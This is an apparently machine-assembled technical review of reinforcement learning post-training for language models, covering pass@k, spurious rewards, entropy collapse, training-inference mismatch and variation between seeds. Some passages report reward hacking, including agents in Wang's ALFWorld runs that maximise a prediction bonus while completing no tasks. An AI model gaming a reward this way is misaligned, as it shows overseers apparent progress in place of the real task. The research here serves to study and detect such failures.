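pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula would give 44% here, and that method is too low on average.

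A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. If all 256 attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce any answer, so the test is only meaningful for a realistic number of attempts.

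### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their main mathematics comparison was between base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and published versions of them trained with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models matched and then surpassed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-weight base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

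They also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points in training.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

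By the end, the model solved nearly three times as many new problems on its first attempt. But given 256 attempts, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems than the base model did.

Lists of the solved problems show the same thing. On AIME'24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, an instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Solving that problem could reflect a new ability, or the starting model may solve it too rarely for the test to detect.

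A model with hundreds of attempts can also guess a final answer without reasoning correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In a school mathematics benchmark, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern.

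Some of the other evidence is weaker. Yue and colleagues argue that the base model could have written the trained model's reasoning, because it assigns that text a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems. They also drew only as many samples as the largest k on each curve, so the scores near that k are noisy. The run in the table used about 460,000 rollouts, roughly a twelfth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

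Sharpening also seems to occur with factual knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on three sets of trivia and factual questions. Trained models had a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. *Beyond Reasoning* concludes that training mainly makes stored facts easier to recall and adds few new ones.

### Which habit from pretraining wins

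Pass@k measures whether a model can find an answer, but two runs can find it in different ways. Tracing such differences back to pretraining is usually difficult because many developers don't publish their data. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on mathematical text and sets of worked answers in recognisable formats. TinyGSM answers are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 answers put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 answers are in prose. The team then ran PPO on school mathematics problems and counted how often each format appeared.

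| Model | Worked answers in pretraining | Formats before PPO | Main format after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | All three sets | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| 150 million weights | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million weights | TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
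| 1 billion weights | All three sets | Mixed, with prose least common | Prose |

In each case, training settled on one format and suppressed the others, often within the first pass over the problems. The format that became dominant was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. In the larger model, prose became dominant although it was the least common format and TinyGSM answers were more accurate at first.

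Under the law of Sinha and colleagues, an outcome gains according to its probability times its advantage, which suggests how similar starting points can lead to opposite results. Treat each format as a single response whose reward is its accuracy. Suppose 62% of answers are in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, 28% are in the TinyGSM format, and the other 10% are always wrong. If TinyGSM answers are right 40% of the time, TinyGSM initially gains more than OpenMathInstruct1 as long as OpenMathInstruct1's accuracy is below about 37%. Above that, OpenMathInstruct1 gains more because it is more common. The accuracies here are invented, but they show how a base model could start so close to the threshold that the rollouts a run happens to sample might determine which format becomes dominant.

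One GRPO run was moving towards prose but then switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy dropped during the switch before recovering. Zhao and colleagues varied the data, the model size and the algorithm but not the seed, so their experiments can't show whether another run with the same settings would have switched too.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 in PPO, the model still gave some answers in prose, its pass@64 stayed stable, and its pass@1 was similar. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 to GRPO, pass@1 was about the same but pass@128 was much lower. A penalty therefore doesn't reliably preserve the base model's alternative outputs, even though the theoretical optimum still gives them some probability.

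### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If the base model already contains the useful behaviour, even a poor reward might bring it out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with each of five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
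| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

The same reward had very different effects on different base models. Qwen made similar gains with very different rewards. Even random rewards, which carry no information about which responses are good, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. In contrast, random and wrong rewards left the OLMo and Llama models roughly where they started or made them worse, and OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards.

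Shao and colleagues trace part of this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

Using code more often probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If code worked equally well on the problems where the model wasn't already using it, using it every time would raise the score only to 60.9%, 11.5 points above the start, but random rewards added 21.4 points. Either code works much better on those problems, or the answers improved in some other way.

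Some of the gains may also have come from test questions the models had already seen in training. On AIME'25, whose questions were written after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list the leakage of test questions into training data among the main reasons reported gains are often too large.

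A paper that tests a new reward only on Qwen models needs a control run with random rewards. Without one, readers can't tell whether the gain came from the new reward or from behaviors that almost any training would have strengthened. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on other model families. They repeated two published methods that need few or no correct labels, and both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

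### Evidence that training can go further

Longer training might produce abilities that short runs don't. NVIDIA tested this in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained R1-Distill-1.5B on about 136,000 tasks in five areas for roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated the resulting model on AIME'24, it scored 45.6%, slightly below the published 48.1% but far above the 28.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for its starting model. The improvement is real, but pass@1 can rise through sharpening alone, so these scores don't establish whether the longer training produced new abilities.

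According to Tu and colleagues, ProRL, a related paper on the same model, found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where that model had been weakest. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such results limit the sharpening account to the training recipes and lengths that researchers have tested. As evidence for that account, it also reports that on several tests, base models sampled with a better method and given no further training came close to or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

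The NVIDIA result doesn't show what long training can do to a raw base model, because R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from R1's reasoning. Such supervised training can itself extend what a model solves. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored well above its base model at every k they tested. The NVIDIA run is also hard to repeat, because its developers reset the reference model when scores fell or levelled off, added new data partway through, and changed the reward after the model began repeating itself. A second team would probably have made some of these decisions differently, so rerunning the training with a new seed would capture only part of the possible variation.

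**Learning to combine skills.** Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a task has four steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 2.5%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 66% of the time. Training has only made four existing skills more reliable, but in a pass@k test the task would look like one that the base model almost never solved and the trained model solves easily.

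Whether models learn such combinations depends on the training tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but did much worse on problems that needed two together, and stayed near zero in most cases that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained one set of models on single insertions or deletions and another on tasks that mixed the two. On mixed tasks, the first set did little or no better than the base models, while the second improved clearly. Training on separate skills wasn't enough in either paper, but the second shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to switch between skills if the training tasks require it.

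The model also needs to know the individual skills first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught Llama-3.2-1B the component skills and then used reinforcement learning on combined tasks. This model scored 36.9% on the hardest type of generalisation tested, while one given only supervised training on combined tasks scored 10.5%. The second model had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of teaching the skills first.

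Extra training may achieve very little if the starting model almost never solves the task. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) asked models to predict the result of applying four text transformations in a row. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy after up to 80 million tokens. Other models first trained on supervised examples of combined transformations, which brought them to about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%, with half the token budget. All scores are averages over three seeds.

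Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used similar help on mathematics problems. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, which gave GRPO little or nothing to reinforce. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before returning to GRPO, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five starting models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that the limit can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone moved it, because the teacher's solutions supplied what the policy had failed to discover.

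A task with a 0.1% success rate can look unsolvable in a pass@256 test, but a model can still learn it over a long run, perhaps much earlier in one run than in another.

### Comparing starting models with seeds

If reinforcement learning works by sharpening the base model, runs from the same base should resemble each other more than runs from different bases. Testing this properly requires several seeds for each of several base models, all trained with the same recipe. A small experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes close, but its starting models differ in their supervised training rather than their pretraining.

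In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to do arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of numbers. Some problems required finding the result of several operations on a given starting value, and others required finding the starting value from the result. One group of models was trained on solutions that worked forwards through the operations, another on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on a random mix. All three groups reached about 80% accuracy on problems with two to five steps. They were then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps.

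| Solutions in supervised training | Accuracy before GRPO, shorter problems | Accuracy after GRPO, longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

At first, the mixed models often picked the wrong method. GRPO taught them to work forwards when the problem gave the starting value and backwards when it gave the result. Models that knew only one method did not discover the other during GRPO. The models' scores before training did not predict this difference.

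Each row covers three runs. All three mixed runs reached at least 95%, so they finished within 5 points of each other. The gap between the mixed and single-method models was at least 35 points. Each run had its own seeds for both the supervised stage and GRPO, so the small spread includes random variation from both stages. Variation from GRPO alone was probably no larger. The result may not carry over to ordinary mathematics, where a model knows many overlapping methods and the best one is less clear.

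Comparisons across papers also suggest that the pretrained model affects the result more than the seed does. *EchoRL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO three times. Its reported margins imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1.2 points on MATH500 and 0.35 points on the average of six mathematics tests. In *Spurious Rewards*, the gain from random rewards on MATH500 differed by roughly 20 points between the same Qwen model and the OLMo and Llama models. That gap is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs in *EchoRL*. The comparison is rough because random rewards may produce more variation between seeds than correct ones, since the responses each run reinforces depend on chance.

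Changing the algorithm also seems to matter less than changing the base model. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On new problems, the trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% at pass@1, up from 10.2% for the base model. At pass@256, they scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. The spread between algorithms also includes chance variation between runs, so differences between seeds were probably small here too.

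A developer comparing base models should subtract each one's score from the score of its trained version, because the trained models may differ only as much as their bases did. The same subtraction works for habits such as answer format and reasoning style. Sampling a base model a few thousand times shows how common each format or style is before training, and the developer should run the most seeds where two or more are almost equally common. Sampling is also useful for reward hacks, which some base models produce more readily than others.

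Even if training only sharpens the base model's distribution, runs from the same base can differ in which problems they can still solve. Suppose a base model solves problems X and Y in 1% of attempts each, so its pass@256 is about 92% on both. One run raises its success rate on X to 50% and loses the ability to solve Y, while another does the reverse. Both runs then have a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@256 of 50% over the two problems, even though they solve different ones.

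Developers can test whether two runs kept different abilities by pooling their attempts. If one run can still solve only problem X and the other only problem Y, a pool of 128 attempts from each almost always solves both. If both runs had kept X and lost Y, the pooled score would stay at 50%. When the pooled score is clearly higher than what either run achieves with the same total number of attempts, the runs have kept different parts of what the base model could do.

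## Recognising runs that lose their diversity or break down

If the policy sharpens until it gives nearly the same response every time, GRPO has nothing left to compare and learning stops. In other runs, responses grow longer and more random until they become gibberish. Runs can also break down because the program that samples the rollouts and the program that updates the weights compute different probabilities for the same policy. Some of these failures occur in every repeated run, while others occur in only some.

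### How a policy runs out of alternatives

Entropy collapse reinforces itself. Each update raises the probability of common correct responses most, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer alternatives. As accuracy rises, more groups contain only correct rollouts and provide no learning signal. The chance that all 16 rollouts in a group are correct is 19% when accuracy on the prompt is 90%, and 85% when it is 99%. A policy that has settled on a wrong answer gets just as little signal, and it no longer samples the responses that could correct it.

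Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly models lose diversity during training. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with no KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy of the policy's choice of next token. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred.

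Whether an update lowers or raises entropy depends on which responses it favours. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability, change in logit)

where the covariance weights each option by its current probability. The formula follows from the definition of entropy, −Σ π log π. Raising one logit by more than the average moves probability to that option, which concentrates the distribution if the option was already likely and spreads it out if the option was rare. In policy-gradient methods, an option's logit rises or falls with its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the likely options are also the good ones.

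In the three-response example from the discussion of theory, the wrong response C is the most likely, with a starting probability of 0.60. One expected step of size 1 raises the entropy from 0.90 to 0.96 because C loses probability. If the correct responses A and B start at 0.70 and 0.10 instead, an expected step of the same size lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.73. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. They take this as a sign that the models were already fairly well calibrated, with higher probabilities on better answers.

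The same formula helps explain an apparent disagreement about how training on wrong answers affects entropy. *EntroPIC* (2025) offers a proof that training on correct samples lowers entropy and training on wrong ones raises it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to suppressing incorrect reasoning. Suppressing a common wrong answer can raise entropy by spreading its probability over the alternatives, while suppressing a rare one can lower entropy by removing an alternative.

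### The ceiling in the fitted curve

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve connects a model's test score R to its entropy H during training:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The curve gives the score as b − a·exp(H), where H is the policy's entropy and the coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the policy is choosing between. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1 and the score is b − a, the highest the curve allows. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, for example, the score is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, so once entropy has fallen to 0.1, further training can add only about two percentage points.

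If the curve holds, runs that share a model, data and recipe should share a and b, and so level off at about the same score. That fits the small spreads in test scores that researchers have found between seeds. The curve doesn't predict which responses each run settles on.

However, this relation is a fit to data and does not establish that losing entropy causes the gain. Lowering the sampling temperature to zero also removes all the entropy, but there is no reason to expect that to make an untrained model's score reach its maximum. Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve only to runs without a KL penalty or other control on entropy.

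A run can have low entropy and still perform well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the training method GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its final models, with three and seven billion weights, still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500. A clearer sign of failure is entropy running out while the score stops improving. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run lost most of its entropy in about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same point. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy that converges this early may have settled on a poor solution.

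The loss of diversity can also show up after training. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Burton gave the model 244 theorems and compared ordinary sampling with a schedule that varied how each proof began.

| Attempts per theorem | Solved with ordinary sampling | Solved with varied openings |
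|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

With ordinary sampling, the last 32 attempts at each theorem added nothing. Rewording the instruction didn't help either. Of the net gain of 17 theorems at 16 attempts, 15 were theorems that most of the other provers' baselines solved without help. The model could prove these theorems but rarely started in the right way.

Burton concludes that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, but the evidence for that is weaker. The base model proved no theorems, so there is no baseline for how varied its proofs would have been. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also favours the most likely openings.

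### Keeping entropy up without letting it explode

The most widely copied remedy changes the clipping rule. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, point out that the usual upper limit of 20% mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to nearly 1 in a single round of updates, but for a token at 0.01, training stops rewarding increases above 0.012. They raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. A token that rises by the full limit each round needs 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50% under the old rule and 16 under the new one. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, removing the upper limit altogether raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, which supports the direction of the effect.

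DAPO began with a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. DAPO then added five changes one after another.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
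| + weight every token equally | 42% |
| + replace prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

The higher limit raised the score by only two points, while replacing uninformative prompts raised it by eight. Replacing prompts does not restore lost entropy, but it keeps every group in the batch useful. The order in which the developers added the changes may have affected how much each seemed to help. The total gain of 20 points is almost certainly not due to luck in training, but steps of one or two points could be, even though each score averages 32 evaluation passes.

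Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their first method, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it randomly picks two in every 10,000 tokens from those with a covariance between 1 and 5. The second, KL-Cov, adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also gives the share as two in 10,000, and its formula measures the penalty relative to the policy just before the update. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one therefore slows changes to the policy without pulling it back towards the base model.

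The documentation of verl, an open-source training program, gives scores for both methods. The averages in the table are unweighted means of the scores on the seven mathematics tests in verl's *Recipe* (2025).

| Method | 7 billion weights, average | 32 billion weights, average | 32 billion weights, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 |
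| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times higher. The gains on the larger model are well above the seed-to-seed spreads other researchers have measured. On the smaller model, which of the two methods scores higher depends on how the results are averaged. The averages verl reports differ from the plain means and put KL-Cov first.

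Neither method guarantees a stable run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. The share of responses with an answer in the requested box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and responses ran on until they hit the length limit. During the breakdown, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so nothing in the recipe could reverse the decline.

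**Exploding entropy.** Entropy that rises too far is also harmful, and *DAPO* links it to gibberish and repetition. One cause is that GRPO gives each response equal weight and divides that weight among the response's tokens, so a token in a bad 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a bad 1,000-token one. This penalises long, rambling failures too weakly, and both length and entropy grow. Weighting every token equally fixed this, though it raised the AIME score by only one point.

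The other common cause is an attempt to prevent collapse. An entropy bonus adds a reward for randomness, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, to the objective. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, the run with a plain bonus began to swing wildly at about the step where GRPO's entropy collapsed. *Scaling Up RL* calls a fixed coefficient notoriously brittle, and also tests a version that switches the bonus on or off to hold entropy near a target. *EntroPIC* adjusts the weights of correct and wrong samples according to current and past deviations from the target. Both approaches require the developer to choose the target.

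*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small search agent whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. Raising the upper clipping limit was not enough in the fourth version. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, the entropy swings gradually died down.

### When sampling and training programs disagree

Most developers generate rollouts with a program chosen for speed, such as vLLM, and update the weights with another, such as Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. Making each program deterministic doesn't solve this, because each can repeat its own results exactly and still differ from the other.

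GRPO assumes that the rollouts come from the policy it is updating. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 10% and the training program gives it 5%, the token appears in the data twice as often as it would under the training program's probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average gap per token is small, but that the largest can reach 1.0, meaning that one program gives a token a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%. A small average gap therefore doesn't rule out large errors on a few tokens.

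Developers can correct the update or reduce the mismatch itself. Importance sampling corrects the update by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.5 in the example above. Truncated importance sampling caps this ratio so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the token-level correction adjusts for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for the chance of having reached that text. That omission can matter in long responses. If the ratio were 1.001 for each of 4,000 tokens, the two programs' probabilities for the whole response would differ by a factor of about 55.

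**Number formats.** *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the mismatch between training and inference to the bfloat16 format, which covers a very wide range of values but keeps only seven bits for the fraction. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps ten, so it is eight times as precise. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart in bfloat16 and 0.001 apart in FP16. The paper argues that pretraining needs the wide range but fine-tuning doesn't, and that using FP16 for both training and inference effectively removes the mismatch.

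According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), two programs that both store numbers in bfloat16 can still get different results because they round at different points. Suppose one operation gives 1.4 and the next doubles it. A program that rounds to whole numbers only at the end gets 3, while one that rounds after each operation gets 2. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the mismatch by making the programs round at the same points, without changing the format.

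### Why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different one. The token then goes through different weights, which can change probabilities greatly. *FP8-RL* (2026) reviews the known fixes, including one made for this problem, Rollout Routing Replay. This method records which experts the sampling program used and makes the training program use the same ones.

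In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (ICML 2026), Dong, Fu and colleagues investigate why the mismatch often grows during training even though the two programs receive the same weights at every step. Rounding alone would not obviously make it grow steadily. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, on mathematics problems and measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of the probability ratio over all tokens in a step.

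Dong and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the programs changes what training optimises. Sampling from a slightly wrong distribution is equivalent to adding an extra term to the objective, the covariance between a token's contribution to the objective and the disagreement between the programs. Training then pushes the weights towards regions where the two increase together, and the disagreement grows. They call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the checker, it can occur even with a perfect checker, because the flaw is in how the objective weights each token.

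Truncated importance sampling made it possible to test whether the extra term from sampling makes the numerical mismatch grow, because it corrects the objective without removing the mismatch. With the correction, the mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation scores improved. But the mismatch still grew, so the extra term can't be the whole cause.

Clipping seems to contribute too. GRPO clips individual tokens, which also changes their relative weights. When Dong and colleagues compared upper clipping limits of 20%, 24% and 28%, mismatch grew faster in runs with more clipping. A higher limit may therefore help with both entropy and stability, at least in this model.

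Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps or clips each response as a whole, based on the geometric mean of its token ratios. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has become 30% more likely and the rest haven't changed. GRPO with a 20% limit would clip that token. GSPO's ratio is 1.00026, inside the upper limit of 1.0004 that Dong and colleagues used, so GSPO would keep every token. The mismatch did not grow abnormally under GSPO, even though GSPO clipped far more of the data early in training (15%, compared with about 0.2% for GRPO). The total amount of clipping is therefore unlikely to be the problem. Uneven weights within a response fit the results better, though GSPO also differs from GRPO in how it calculates its updates.

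Dong and colleagues tested causation more directly by distorting token weights to see what would restart the growth that GSPO had avoided. They conclude that the breakdown comes from a gradual shift in what the model is optimised to do, not simply from random noise. All of these experiments used a single model on A100 GPUs, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or hardware.

### What failure does to variation between runs

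Two collapsed runs may agree completely or not at all. For a question with two equally good answers, A and B, the table compares the average entropy of two runs with the entropy of their pooled answers. The difference between these entropies measures how much the runs disagree.

| What the two runs do | Average entropy within runs | Entropy of pooled answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give A and B equally often | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
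| Both always give A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One always gives A, the other always B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The entropy that developers normally log is zero in both collapsed cases, so it can't show whether the runs agree. According to the theory of tie-breaking, the runs should agree where one answer is clearly the most likely under the base model, and may settle on different answers where none is. A remedy that keeps both answers in use would increase the variety within each run and make the runs more similar to each other. For long responses, the developer can apply the same calculation to categories such as the final answer or the method used. Burton's prover would be a good subject for this test, because a second run that settled on different openings should prove some of the theorems that the first run misses.

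Some training setups break down in every run. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, using GRPO with an extra reward for predicting the agent's next observation. All eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happens, so they predicted perfectly but completed no tasks.

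The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all fail the task and earn prediction bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as if some had succeeded. Bonuses ten times smaller would give the same advantages. When Wang removed only the division, the four-billion-weight model's success rate late in training was 51.6%, compared with about 1% with the division. This was slightly above the 49.5% of a run without the bonuses.

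Wang also tried teaching the predictions by adding a supervised loss on the correct prediction text alongside GRPO. With a four-billion-parameter model, none of the ten ALFWorld runs that used this kind of supervised loss collapsed. With an eight-billion-parameter model, three seeds of the version with correct predictions gave very different results.

| Seed | Course of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
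| 0 | Success fell to zero by step 20 | 0% in all 27 remaining evaluations |
| 42 | Three evaluations at zero between steps 20 and 30, then recovery | 85.0% on the final test |
| 96 | Success reached 71.9% | 0% from about step 85 |

The same model trained without the extra loss scored 45.0%. The recipe produced a result far above that baseline and two complete failures.

Wang interprets the results as evidence of two distinct end states, with the seed determining which one a run reaches. But training stopped at step 150, and the run with seed 96 had been doing very well before it failed, so the run with seed 42 might also have failed later. In that case, there would be only one stable end state, which runs reach at different times. Longer runs would help to separate these explanations.

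Three further runs with eight billion parameters stayed healthy. One used shuffled predictions, one halved the weight of the extra loss, and one kept the prompt but dropped the loss. Together they suggest that correct predictions at full weight cause the failures. But if every run with the extra loss had a two-in-three chance of failing, the two that used it here would still both stay healthy 11% of the time. Wang says that the six runs support "a structural description, not a rate estimate". Two failures in three runs are compatible with any true failure rate from 9% to 99%. The recipe also differs from ordinary GRPO, so the result shows that such splits can happen but doesn't establish how common they are.

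The timing of a breakdown can also create variation between runs. If two runs of the Clip-Cov recipe broke down 400 steps apart, one could score about 60% and the other almost zero at the same step, although both would end up in the same state. Plotting scores over time, rather than comparing only final checkpoints, reveals the difference in timing.

### Warning signs

Catching a failure early matters because it may be impossible to undo. After a collapse, Wang tried training the model for 120 more steps, gradually removing the prediction reward, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation. None of these worked, although withdrawing the reward early enough did prevent a collapse. Wang also tested a simple alarm that went off when entropy had declined, predictions were at least 95% accurate and episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. It went off before all three collapses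 in the test, by 73, 53 and 13 steps, and gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Entropy alone would have been misleading, because it rose again after the collapse.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy approaches zero and the test score stops rising | Entropy collapse | The share of groups with identical rewards, and pass@k compared with the starting model |
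| Entropy is low but the test score is still rising | Possibly nothing | Whether pass@k at large k is falling |
| Entropy and response length rise together | Exploding entropy | The longest rollouts, the size of any entropy bonus, and whether long responses get less weight per token |
| Responses hit the length limit and boxed answers disappear | A breakdown in which nearly every rollout fails | The share of groups that fail completely, and the last healthy checkpoint |
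| Token probabilities in the two programs drift apart | Mismatch between sampling and training | The spread and maximum of the probability ratio, number formats, and a short rerun with truncated importance sampling |
| The drift is much worse in a mixture-of-experts model | Different choices of expert | Which experts each program uses for the same tokens |
| A secondary reward nears its maximum while task success falls | Normalisation that magnifies the secondary reward | Advantages in groups where every rollout fails, and a rerun without division by the standard deviation |
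| One seed fails and another does very well | Two end states, or the same breakdown at different times | Score curves for every seed, longer training, and more seeds to estimate the failure rate |

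## Judging whether a reward hack would appear again in another run

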